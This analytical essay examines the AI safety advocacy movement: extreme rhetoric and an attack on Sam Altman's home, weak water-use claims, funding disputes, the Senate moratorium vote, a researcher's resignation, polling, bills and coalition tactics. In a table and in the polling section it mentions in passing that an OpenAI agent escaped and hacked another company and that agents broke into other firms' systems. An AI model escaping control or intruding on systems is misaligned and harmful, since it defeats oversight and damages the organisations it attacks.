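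The article also prompted John Sherman, a video producer in Baltimore who says he had known nothing about AI, to start a podcast about extinction risk. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) later hired him as its director of public engagement. He lasted just over two weeks, according to Transformer. CAIS let him go over podcast clips in which he had said that the right response to the AI race was to go to the companies' labs and "burn them down".

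CAIS said the connotation of such statements didn't reflect its values. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI down once it understood the danger. Transformer notes that he has continued to speak about AI in intense terms. CAIS acted quickly, but had evidently not listened to enough of the podcast before hiring him.

Sherman's older recordings kept causing trouble for other people. His 2024 documentary, *Near Midnight in Suicide City*, featured both Stop AI and Elmore. After the lockdown he removed it from the internet, along with a long interview with Kirchner, but Weiss-Blatt had already saved copies. After the attack on Altman's home, she cited the film as an example of Elmore's escalating rhetoric about doom, but acknowledged that Elmore never advocates violence. Advocates who have always followed the rules can therefore still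 be harmed by having appeared alongside people who later broke them.

Weiss-Blatt argues more broadly that if prominent people insist extinction is imminent, it "should not be surprising" when someone takes extreme action. This is partly plausible, since someone who is sure that a company is about to kill his family can talk himself into treating an attack on it as self-defence. But company heads have issued similar warnings. OpenAI's founders set it up partly because they feared what AI might do, and in 2017 Elon Musk called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation. Any rule against campaigners mentioning extinction would also have to apply to the people building the systems.

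Advocates could distinguish between predicting what a technology might do and accusing particular people of murder. Listeners can examine the claim "This could kill everyone" and reject it. Stop AI went much further when it described OpenAI's work as the "attempted murder of everyone and every living thing on earth", and when Reichstadter said of the company's staff, "These people want to see you dead." These statements accuse particular people of wanting to kill, which is inaccurate because people who build dangerous things mostly don't want anyone to die. A movement could give up such accusations without softening its view of the risk.

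### Water and other weak claims

Many opponents of data centres say that AI is using up the country's water, a claim that is popular because it is easy to picture. A new data centre can strain the local supply in some dry places, but the claim is weak for the United States as a whole. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that all American data centres directly consumed about 17 billion gallons in 2023, about a twentieth of what the country withdraws from rivers, lakes and aquifers in a single day. The power stations that supplied them consumed roughly 12 times as much, but the total for the year was still less than one day's withdrawals. Data centres have grown a great deal since then, but from a very small share.

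One of the best-known errors appeared in Karen Hao's bestselling book *Empire of AI* (2025), which compared the water a planned Google data centre in Chile might use with what the local population used. Andy Masley, a blogger who has written at length about AI and the environment, noticed that the ratio was far too high. Hao, who is a journalist and not an AI safety campaigner, found that a confusion of units had inflated it about a thousandfold, and she published a correction.

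Errors like this help AI companies. In India in February 2026, Altman dismissed the water claims as fake but conceded that AI's total energy use was a fair concern. Because the water claims were so easy to attack, he could sound reasonable about energy use, which was the stronger complaint.

Some of the correction has come from within the movement's creator programmes. Avisha NessAiver's video for Plz Don't Kill Us got over 800,000 likes, and he added qualifications in a second one. Masley's long essay on the same subject got 452 likes, according to Transformer. The loose approach therefore produced an unplanned but effective correction, though nobody knows how many of those viewers had believed the original claim.

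The dispute matters most for alliances. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI evaluation, told Transformer that AI safety people and broader anti-AI groups have trouble agreeing on subjects such as water use. He feared that an alliance between them would fill up with passionate people who misunderstand the situation. Experts may think a safety group dishonest if it stays silent about water, but its allies may reasonably question its loyalty if it corrects them in public.

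People worried about extinction have also made weak claims. As Weiss-Blatt notes in Techdirt, Stop AI warned on its first website of runaway self-improvement and doom from any model trained with more than 10^23 arithmetic operations. OpenAI's GPT-3 had passed that level in 2020, four years before Stop AI existed. The group later dropped the claim and proposed a permanent ban on neural networks trained with more than 10^25 operations, with life in prison for violations, although companies had already trained dozens of models above that limit.

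None of this shows that a false claim has led to a lost vote or a changed law. Campaigners against data centres have drawn bigger crowds than anyone else in the movement, even though some of them repeated the weakest version of the water argument. If such claims do harm, it is more likely to happen when an expert or a legislator's aide checks a figure, and that would be hard for outsiders to see.

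### Who is paying?

When Plz Don't Kill Us launched, Marc Andreessen, whose investment firm helps fund the pro-AI political network Leading the Future, called AI doomerism "a Berkeley lifestyle grift fueled by unaccountable dark money". Dark money usually means political spending whose source the public can't trace. The accusation fit Plz Don't Kill Us poorly, since MIRI's support was public. It fit Humans First better, because its chair, Amy Kremer, wouldn't disclose the size of its loan from CAIS.

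Andreessen was in a weak position to complain about paid creators. His firm had finished its own eight-week content course, the New Media Fellowship, a couple of weeks earlier. By April 2026 Leading the Future had reported raising more than $75 million and claimed to have raised $140 million, over 100 times what PauseAI says it has spent since 2023. The accusation is hypocritical but could still be true, and voters may end up distrusting both sides.

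The fellows at Plz Don't Kill Us were mostly unbothered when Transformer asked whether they were manufacturing a grassroots movement. "That does fit the technical definition," one said. Another argued that artists have always needed resources and that audiences still decide whether to like them. That may be true of art, but it doesn't address Leicht's worry that politicians will discount public anger if somebody paid for it.

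Opponents have made similar accusations against much more professional advocates. In October 2023, Politico reported that a network funded by Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, was paying the salaries of AI advisers in congressional offices and federal agencies. In 2025, during a legal fight with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised it and asked whether he was funding them. One of them, Encode, was then campaigning for California's SB 53 and said it had no money from Musk. The governor signed the bill soon afterwards.

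These cases suggest that avoiding protesters and influencers doesn't protect a movement from questions about money. Insider advocacy may even invite more suspicion, because it happens out of public view. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher, has said that outsiders struggle to know how far to trust the movement's stated motives when they "tend to lead to the same outcomes as deliberate power-seeking". Daniel Filan, another researcher, said by analogy that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, you might think something was going wrong.

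There is a little testimony that this reputation has reached Washington. A former Biden official told Politico that Silicon Valley considers effective altruists, whose movement funded much early AI safety work, almost as left-wing as Senator Elizabeth Warren, while people on the left in Washington think they're "the devil". This is one anonymous person's account, and it concerns a small, well-connected community, not careless campaigners.

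### Did any of this change policy?

Support for regulation does not appear to have fallen after the incidents, and friendly legislators do not appear to have backed away. One might expect one or the other if extreme advocates had seriously damaged AI policy work.

| Episode | What followed | What else was going on |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's Time article, March 2023 | A US executive order and a British safety institute by November | ChatGPT had made AI a major public issue |
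| OpenAI's subpoenas to critics, 2025 | California enacted SB 53 in September | The bill was milder than its predecessor, and Anthropic endorsed it |
| The lockdown, November 2025 | In December, New York's governor signed a frontier AI law and President Trump issued an order against state AI laws | Both were in progress before the lockdown |
| The attack on Altman's home, April 2026 | In September, more than 70 British MPs and peers backed a ban on superintelligence, and Sanders introduced one in Congress | An OpenAI agent had escaped and hacked another company in July |

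The table can't show that the episodes were harmless, because in every row something larger could have hidden a loss of support. Perhaps 100 British politicians would have backed the ban without the attack in San Francisco, or perhaps the attack made no difference to them. But a collapse in support would have been visible, and there wasn't one. ControlAI's tally of briefed lawmakers also kept growing after March 2026, so plenty of offices were apparently still willing to hear arguments about extinction.

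The polls are also reassuring. The AI Policy Institute's June survey and the Rutgers survey in August, both taken after the attack, still found majorities in favour of regulation. But they don't show how the attack changed opinion, which would require asking the same questions shortly before and after it. A poll about AI policy would also miss any rise in hostility to activists, which could happen without reducing support for regulation, as some of the experiments on radical protest found.

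Public figures used the attack against the movement, but the loudest were already its opponents. Krishnan worked for an administration that had rescinded Biden's executive order long before the attack on Altman's home. Goldman, Feiner, The Philadelphia Inquirer and Duffy, in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*, quote company staff, officials, academics and campaigners on what the attack meant. None of them quotes a legislator who had supported an AI safety bill and then abandoned it because of the violence. A legislator who did so would have little reason to admit it, and a quietly cancelled meeting leaves no public record.

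Academics and campaigners disagree about the likely effect. Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI, told Duffy that he feared more violence, which could make an overwhelmingly peaceful movement look bad. Doug McAdam, the sociologist who studied Freedom Summer, said that radical outbursts have historically made moderates more credible, and that this movement was "gaining visibility and leverage" even as people criticised its fringe. McAdam's history is sound, but radicals help moderates this way only if people can tell the two apart. That was unusually difficult here because a suspect had posted on PauseAI's server and because PauseAI and Stop AI, two separate groups, have similar names.

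The groups closest to these incidents have suffered the clearest damage. Stop AI lost both founders, and one of its five remaining leaders, Valerie Sizemore, told Goldman that some members were anxious about being linked to the attack. Sherman lost a job. PauseAI and PauseAI US had to spend time answering for a man they barely knew. These harms are real, but they don't show that careless advocates have set back AI policy. So far, that claim is based on reasonable fears and a few anecdotes. It could still turn out to be true, especially after a fatal attack or during a close vote.

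### Would silence be safer?

If alarming talk inspires violence, the movement might protect people, and itself, by saying less in public. PauseAI disagrees, arguing that the alternative to an organised, peaceful movement is "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone", with no one to urge restraint. Sizemore likewise concluded from the attack that nonviolent organising mattered more than ever, because it could "give people something other than violence to do".

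Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, partly agrees. He told Goldman that the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the early nineteenth century, turned to violence after nobody listened to their concerns. He thinks ignoring people's worries about AI can breed resentment and, at the margins, more extreme behaviour. He also thinks it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of campaign groups. Transformer also cites climate activists, who have described an existential threat for decades without producing the violence one might expect if such messages reliably radicalised people.

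The climate comparison is encouraging but imperfect. Most climate campaigners describe damage that builds up over decades, while some AI campaigners say everyone could be dead within a few years. A deadline that short makes slow political work look pointless. Kirchner, explaining why being arrested was not a concern, said a criminal record doesn't matter if "we're going to be dead here pretty soon".

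GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026) cites a study that found a robust association between fear of technology and support for political violence among American adults. Fear might lead people to accept violence, or people who already accept it might be more fearful in general. Even if fear is the cause, the result doesn't show whether a campaign group makes frightened people more dangerous by alarming them further or less dangerous by giving them something to do.

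Anti-technology violence also has sources that the movement doesn't control. Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, killed three people with homemade bombs long before there was an AI safety movement. Days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired 13 shots at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note saying "No data centers". Police hadn't identified a suspect or a motive, but nothing in the note suggests a fear of superintelligence. Princeton's Bridging Divides Initiative counted at least six cases in a year of threats or harassment against local officials over AI policy or data centres. If PauseAI closed, people would still have these grievances and would still hear about extinction from the heads of AI companies.

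The cases of Kirchner and Moreno-Gama give some support to each side. Kirchner had a peaceful outlet for more than a year, as a leader of a group that held protests almost constantly, and reportedly abandoned nonviolence anyway, so an outlet isn't enough for everyone. But because he belonged to a group, other people noticed the change in him, cut him off from its money and warned the police before anyone outside the group was hurt.

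If the allegations are true, Moreno-Gama had found two organised movements but taken little part in either. PauseAI's moderators warned him about one message. Stop AI told him that talk of violence would get him banned, and he went quiet there. Both responses kept the forums orderly, but neither group knew him well enough to anticipate what he might do next.

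## What have broad campaigns on AI won, and what happened to their message?

Careless advocates seem to have harmed the movement less than many people feared, but that doesn't show that broad campaigns achieve anything. Leicht expects other causes to take over these campaigns, so that any victories do little to reduce existential risk. Four episodes between July 2025 and October 2026 provide a rough test of that prediction. No single organisation decided what everybody else said in any of them.

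### The vote against a moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's tax and spending bill, which included a clause to stop states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, rewrote the clause so that it offered states new federal broadband money in return for accepting the moratorium. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause.

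The clause's opponents had little else in common. Forty state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress against it, and so did 17 Republican governors and about 260 state legislators. These officials mostly objected to losing their own powers. Child safety groups wanted states to be able to regulate chatbots and social media. Musicians wanted to keep a Tennessee law against AI imitations of their voices. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, saw the clause as a favour to technology companies that many conservatives distrust.

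Few of these people talked about extinction. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the House bill without noticing the clause, came closer than most. She said nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years, so it was dangerous to limit what the states could do.

Several AI safety groups also worked against the moratorium, including Encode, the Future of Life Institute and Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington group that lobbies for AI regulation. Dario Amodei criticised it in the New York Times. The safety groups could explain to less specialised allies what the clause would do, which was probably useful. But governors rarely need outsiders to persuade them to defend their powers, and most of this coalition would very likely have formed without the safety groups.

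The margin exaggerates the opposition. Republicans held 53 seats, so if every Democrat voted to remove the clause, four Republicans were enough to defeat it. Once Cruz saw that he had lost, he voted to remove it himself.

Two days earlier, the coalition had nearly split. Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn agreed on a five-year moratorium that would exempt state laws on children's online safety and on people's voices and likenesses, provided those laws didn't put an undue burden on AI. This offered something to parents and musicians, among the coalition's most sympathetic members, but the deal didn't exempt laws on catastrophic risk, the concern of people worried about losing control of AI. Critics argued that the burden condition would make the exemptions worthless, and Blackburn abandoned the deal within about a day, though it might have held if the exemptions had been written more carefully.

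Safety advocates gained a great deal from an argument that was mostly about other issues. California and New York both passed laws on the most advanced models before the end of the year, and the moratorium would have put both laws at risk. The coalition had an unusually easy task because its members only had to agree on deleting a clause. The musicians and the governors would have agreed on little if they had tried to write an AI law together.

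### Data centres

Local groups have obstructed far more data centre construction than any AI safety organisation has. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, counted 142 such groups in 24 states in its first report, which ran to March 2025. It estimated that they had helped to block $18 billion of projects and delay another $46 billion. For the following three months, it counted 20 blocked or delayed projects worth $98 billion. Heatmap, a news site about energy and climate, counted only cancellations and found at least 25 after local opposition in 2025, about four times as many as in 2024.

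These figures are rougher than they look. Developers announce the values themselves, a few enormous proposals account for much of the total, and a delayed data centre may still open. Some developers would have cancelled anyway because they couldn't get electricity or money.

It's also unclear how much a local victory slows AI. In August 2025, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected the Project Blue development after residents objected, largely over its water use. The site lay outside the city, so the developer went ahead without the council and changed the design to use much less water. That autumn, Microsoft dropped a site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, and said it would look for another nearby. Both companies had to change their plans, but neither outcome did much to limit the AI models anyone could train.

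This is a more precise version of the capture worry. A company can often resolve complaints about water, noise or electricity prices by spending money, and still build the same computers. That gives the neighbours who complained a reason to be satisfied, but it doesn't address the concerns of people who want fewer data centres because they fear superintelligence.

Opposition to data centres may still help AI safety indirectly, by showing politicians that voters care about AI. In December 2025 Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on new data centres, and more than 230 organisations, led by the environmental group Food & Water Watch, asked Congress for one. Nine months later Sanders was proposing to ban superintelligence, and Food & Water Watch was helping to organise a walkout to freeze AI. The data-centre campaign clearly didn't stop either of them from taking up a demand that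 went well beyond data centres, though it doesn't deserve all the credit, since Sanders had other reasons to worry about AI.

### A resignation in September

The message that AI might kill everyone reached its largest audience without a campaign. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon posted on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives".

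Hopkins (2026), in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*, reported that the post had 104 million views by the next day and that The Wall Street Journal had covered it within hours. It had 169 million views and 164,000 reposts within a week, according to Osterhout (2026), in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity*. X counts a view whenever a post appears on somebody's screen, so these numbers aren't comparable with views of a ControlAI video. Even so, no organisation in the movement has come close to these numbers.

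Coxon's colleagues probably did as much as he did to keep the story in the news. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. CBS News reported that figure to a mainstream audience in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). Samuel Marks, also at Anthropic, wrote that extinction could happen "in the next few years". Two days later, Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that AI might kill everyone and that "we need to slow down".

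The researchers led with extinction rather than a familiar worry and gave a frightening number with little explanation, which anyone following the message tests would have advised against. But those tests hold the speaker constant or leave the speaker out, and here the speakers mattered most. Coxon gave up his shares in the company to speak out, and Hubinger contradicted the commercial interest of the company he still worked for, whereas a professional campaigner saying the same words would have had nothing comparable to lose.

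Sceptics did attack Coxon's credentials. In a reply that got about 20,000 views, the political scientist Ian Bremmer wrote that he was surprised anyone could reach such a definite conclusion "after six weeks on the job". Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reports that Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, and he had worked at OpenAI before that.

Then the heads of the companies joined in. On 12 September Dario Amodei published a long essay that called on the leading American companies to cooperate in slowing AI development. Elon Musk and Sam Altman endorsed it, according to *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026). This came closer than anything before it to the conditional pause that Stop the AI Race had been demanding, but a call for a slowdown is much weaker than a promise to pause. The essay also followed four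 days of uproar about Anthropic's own staff, so while the protests may have had some influence on Amodei, he was under more immediate pressures.

### What the polls found

Within days, Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico, on 13–15 September. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, including 17% who thought it "almost certain". About half believed that AI leaders' warnings of extinction were sincere, while 26% thought they were marketing.

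Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Many people therefore seem to distrust these executives but believe their warnings, perhaps because a warning about one's own product is hard to dismiss as a sales pitch.

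We can't tell from these numbers how many people Coxon persuaded. We would need answers to the same question from just before his post, and agents had already been breaking into other companies' systems that summer, which may also have changed people's views. The closest we have to a before-and-after comparison is Quinnipiac's question on whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In September 53% expected more harm, about the same as in March. News about extinction may not affect what people think of the AI they use every day, or people may have already made up their minds about it.

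People's answers about what to do with AI development depend heavily on the options they are given. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted to pause development and 31% wanted to continue. Quinnipiac offered four choices, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until somebody can evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. A campaign that says "slow down" therefore starts with many more supporters than one that says "stop", although many people will accept "pause" if the only alternative is continuing.

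The worst news for the movement was about party politics. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compared answers from 2023 and 2026, and YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) asked in late September how serious the risks were. The table shows their results alongside the Politico poll's.

| View | Left | Right |
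|---|---|---|
| Concerned about AI ending humanity, 2023 | 42% of liberals | 45% of conservatives |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity, 2026 | 61% of liberals | 44% of conservatives |
| The risks of AI are very serious | 53% of Democrats | 29% of Republicans |
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 70% of Harris voters | 60% of Trump voters |
| Pause development | 58% of Harris voters | 44% of Trump voters |
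| Continue development | 28% of Harris voters | 40% of Trump voters |

Over three years of campaigns, incidents and warnings, concern about AI rose a great deal among liberals but not among conservatives. Trump dismisses the danger, which may be enough to explain why his supporters haven't become more concerned. Holly Elmore had predicted that AI would become a party issue whatever campaigners did, and that seems to be starting. But the gap was still fairly narrow on whether to pause AI, the question that matters most to her, with slightly more Trump voters wanting a pause than wanting to continue.

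### What politicians did

Dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for urgent action in the days after Coxon's post. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI, and Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a bipartisan select committee. BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026) reports that Cruz, who had pushed for the moratorium a year earlier, pointed to legislation on AI's "catastrophic risks" when he appeared on a daytime talk show.

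Others responded to the alarm with requests that had little to do with extinction specifically. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, wanted to "pump the brakes" until the country had mandatory safeguards and a testing regime, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas had introduced a bill with the Democrat Ted Lieu to require a kill switch in AI systems. He asked for "prudent policymaking" and said AI needed to flourish.

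People with the power to act were less impressed. Trump said he had no concerns about human extinction. The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026) reports that Pentagon officials dismissed the warnings as another round of data-centre panic. Coxon hadn't been complaining about data centres, but officials who wanted to discount his views could group him with people who had. A broad coalition can hurt its most expert members by making them easier to dismiss in this way.

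The House had only four working days left before the election, and Speaker Mike Johnson gave no sign that he planned to use them for AI safety. He did plan a vote on a narrow bill about data centres. Solender says many Democrats talked about AI as something to deal with in 2027 if they won a majority.

The most direct evidence so far that alarming predictions can put a legislator off comes from one of Solender's sources, a senior Democrat on a House committee who spoke anonymously. The lawmaker thought Coxon was wrong and said that people who make "extreme predictions like that" usually undermine their own credibility. But an advocate can evidently make AI hard to ignore even for a politician they fail to convince. The same lawmaker supported the select committee, partly because it would spare their own staff the work of learning about AI.

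### The walkout to freeze AI

Irreplaceable launched in August 2026, about a month before Coxon resigned. Its founders include climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and national unions. The campaign had no control over what Coxon, Hubinger, Gao, Amodei and Altman said, but for its walkout on 20 October it quoted them near the top of its website, under the heading "In their own words".

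Irreplaceable's list of partners grew from 18 to 22 before the day. At least three of them, Humans in Control, Evitable and Stop the AI Race, work mainly on the dangers of advanced AI. Most of the rest are established progressive groups, such as the Women's March, the climate group Sunrise Movement, the consumer group Public Citizen and National Nurses United. None of the partners is obviously conservative. Relying on established progressive groups helped Irreplaceable assemble the coalition quickly, but because opinion is dividing along party lines, Republican politicians will find the coalition's demand easy to dismiss.

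All the partners endorsed "Freeze AI Now" but kept their own reasons for supporting it. Irreplaceable tells supporters that they shouldn't have to give up "our careers, our backyards, our privacy, or our lives" for AI companies' profit. The extinction warning is prominent on the national site but seems somewhat less prominent at local events. Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026) describes plans for speeches about jobs, the economy, democracy, the environment and public safety. Outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco, one sign read "Water For People, Not Data Centers". An organiser from Stop the AI Race also spoke there, so people worried about catastrophe were still taking part.

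Turnout was small where reporters counted it. KQED saw about two dozen people at OpenAI's office, and News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) reported dozens of students at SUNY Purchase, a public university north of New York City. KQED also reported that activists rallied across 50 cities and college campuses, but nobody seems to have published a reliable national count. If 50 events drew 25 to 100 people each, the total would be 1,250 to 5,000, though the largest rallies could change that a lot.

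Even the low turnout estimate would make the walkout one of the larger protests the movement has held about AI itself. *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history* describes a Stop the AI Race march earlier in 2026 with roughly 150 people. But one partner, National Nurses United, has more than 200,000 members, so the turnout of two dozen in San Francisco suggests that the partners mostly endorsed the walkout but brought few people, though it was held on a Tuesday, when most of those members were at work.

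Spreading the demand across many groups clearly worked better than gathering everyone in one place, but it is less clear that a broader message brought in more people. The Stop the AI Race march in July drew far more people in San Francisco with one narrow demand, though it was on a Saturday. Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, says he joined because the demand was so precise, and wouldn't have marched against the "diffuse concept of 'AI BAD'". A vague message can evidently lose people as well as gain them, though Sloan is only one novelist, and a precise demand about company heads may put off someone who is angry about her electricity bill.

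### Bills, and who can take credit for them

The dates rule out some of the credit campaigners might claim for legislation. Sanders and Greg Casar introduced their bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence in September, so the October walkout can't have caused it. Coxon's resignation probably didn't either. On 11 September Solender quoted Sanders as saying that he and Casar would "soon" introduce the bill, and a ban with prison terms is unlikely to have been drafted in the three days since the resignation. Irreplaceable's website dates a statement from Sanders about the bill to 3 September. If that date is right, the bill was announced before the resignation, but it is then odd that Sanders was still saying "soon" on 11 September.

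The resignation could have changed how much attention the bill got and how many people were willing to support it. Lieu's kill switch bill also existed already, and a week of panic gave him a reason to talk about it. Goldstone thought challengers tend to win in a crisis, and September was at least a small one. Legislators with a draft ready could use it straight away, while those without one mostly asked for meetings.

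Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. One of them, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

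The limit on the growth of capabilities resembles what several campaigns ask for, including the slowdown in Team Human's petition and Irreplaceable's programme. It also resembles what Amodei asked for in September. A sponsor could have got the idea from the campaigns, from Amodei, from the incidents with escaped agents or from her own staff, and we can't tell which without testimony from the people who wrote the draft. None of the three proposals is law. Any that passed Congress would need either the signature of a Republican president who isn't worried about extinction or enough votes to override his veto. The Democrats won the midterm elections in November, so those who promised to act in 2027 will soon have the chance.

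All three proposals would leave stronger state laws in place, perhaps partly because of the moratorium vote. Legislators learned in 2025 how many governors, parents and musicians would object if Congress took those laws away, and many of the same people would presumably object again.

### Did other causes capture the movement?

Existential risk has not dropped out of the conversation, so capture in that sense hasn't happened. More Americans heard about the risk of extinction from AI in September 2026 than in any month before, and a coalition with many climate groups and unions put the warning on its website. Hoes and Gilardi found that readers can worry about present harms and extinction at once, and organisations seem able to do so too.

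Leicht worried more about what a movement will accept, and by that standard the record is mixed. Allies with other motives are safest to rely on when nobody can satisfy them separately, but Cruz tried to satisfy them with his exemptions, and the developer in Tucson tried with its new design.

"Freeze AI" is harder to break up in this way. If Congress froze the development of more powerful systems, the nurse worried about her job and the researcher worried about extinction would both get what they asked for. The same is true of the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be safe and strong public support for building it. The reasons it listed ranged from people becoming economically obsolete to human extinction. Steve Bannon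 and Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser, both signed it, along with more than 100,000 other people.

The declaration that campaigners ratified in New Orleans in March 2026 kept a prohibition of this kind but added many other principles, on matters such as children, concentrated power and companies' legal liability. A longer list gives more organisations a reason to sign. It also makes it easier for politicians to claim they support the declaration without acting on superintelligence, much as members of Congress could back a nuclear freeze and still vote for the MX missile.

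Public opinion will probably push in that direction. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% said they worried more about humans using AI to do harm, while 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents. A politician who follows the majority will start with fraud, weapons and surveillance. Some of the resulting laws, such as independent safety standards, would help with both dangers, but others would help only with human misuse.

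Nobody has yet offered Irreplaceable's partners a deal that would split them. Congress could, for example, propose money for retraining workers and a rule that data centres must pay for their own electricity, with nothing on superintelligence. National Nurses United and Food & Water Watch would have good reasons to accept, and Stop the AI Race would not. The partners have agreed on a slogan, but they haven't said publicly how they would respond to such an offer.

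## How can independent groups coordinate without sharing one message?

Irreplaceable's partners share one demand and are free to differ on almost everything else. Groups can also agree on rules of conduct, such as staying nonviolent and correcting errors, without agreeing on a demand. Or they can keep in touch, use different names for different tactics, and offer each other optional fact sheets and training. The AI safety movement already has some of each kind of coordination, mostly unplanned.

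### Linked groups and hidden leaders

*People, Power, Change* (1970), by the anthropologists Luther Gerlach and Virginia Hine, is the classic description of a movement with no centre. They studied Pentecostal churches and Black Power, and found many small groups that kept splitting, merging and founding new ones. Each movement had several leaders, but none could give orders to the whole movement. The groups stayed linked because people belonged to more than one, speakers travelled between them, and members shared basic beliefs and opponents.

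Gerlach and Hine thought this structure made movements hard to stop. An opponent who discredited one leader left the others in place, and a failed tactic mostly hurt the group that tried it. However, they studied movements that were already growing, so they couldn't tell how many others with the same structure had faded.

The protests in San Francisco fit this description well. Guido Reichstadter moved from PauseAI to Stop AI and then began acting on his own. Morgan (2026), who spent time with activists there, reports that Reichstadter's hunger strike outside Anthropic in September 2025 inspired Michael Trazzi to start his own in London. When Trazzi's group, Stop the AI Race, marched on Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI in March 2026, Reichstadter and Stop AI took part, according to Futurism. Members of Extinction Rebellion, the climate protest group, mentor Stop AI.

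In the early 1970s, many women's liberation groups refused to have leaders. The political scientist and activist Jo Freeman argued in her essay *The Tyranny of Structurelessness* that these groups had leaders anyway, usually a circle of friends who settled matters between meetings. The groups couldn't remove these people because they had never chosen them. Nor could they replace the few women whom journalists, needing someone to quote, had turned into spokespeople. Freeman wanted groups to choose leaders openly, give them defined tasks and rotate the jobs.

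PauseAI used to have a similar problem. A leadership team of about 20 people set its direction, but different members attended each meeting, and much of the decision-making happened on a sprawling Discord server. Since December 2025 it has had a small executive team that reports to a board, and a rule that anything not written down doesn't count.

Freeman's argument also applies to the movement as a whole. No group chose Jacob Coxon as a spokesman, but reporters will keep calling him. Funders are a more important example. A foundation that decides which of ten groups can hire staff has more influence than most of those groups' leaders, even if it never comments on a message.

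### PauseAI's rules and its split with Stop AI

PauseAI is a volunteer network, but its national chapters must all adopt the same mission, public positions, messaging guidance and code of conduct. They may add to these but not contradict them. Local groups pass media enquiries to their national chapter, and important enquiries go to the international communications director. Chapters use the PauseAI name under a licence that the international organisation can revoke. They decide nearly everything else for themselves. The French chapter, for example, collected safety pledges from candidates in municipal elections and turned its campaign around a G7 summit into a kit that other chapters could reuse.

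PauseAI's code of conduct bans violence and requires members to obey the law. Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner wanted to break the law nonviolently. "I kicked them out," Holly Elmore told Goldman. Expelling them meant that PauseAI didn't have to answer for the doors they later blocked, but it also ended whatever influence PauseAI had over them.

Stop AI then had its own dispute, this time partly about the message. In autumn 2025 it elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, who thought people "just kind of shut down" when they get too scared. Under him, the group began talking about more than extinction. Morgan reports that Kirchner, apparently frustrated by the change, stormed out of a planning meeting that November. Hall was the member he then assaulted. Reichstadter had already left in August, after other internal disputes. A leadership council now runs Stop AI. One of its members, Wynd Kaufmyn,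 says the group wants to be honest about the danger without making the message "all doom".

The two splits suggest that a group can lose people by enforcing a rule on tactics or by softening its message. PauseAI lost its most confrontational members early, before either of them had renounced nonviolence, which was probably better than losing them afterward.

A federation's weak point is money. *One year of PauseAI UK* reported that the international organisation could fund the British chapter only until the middle of 2026 and expected to run out of money that October. The international organisation said it needed $300,000 a year just to survive. The French chapter was less exposed because it had more than 100 paying members and paid its own staff. Chapters that depend on the centre for money have a good reason to follow its rules, but they may have to close if the centre runs out.

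### What can groups share?

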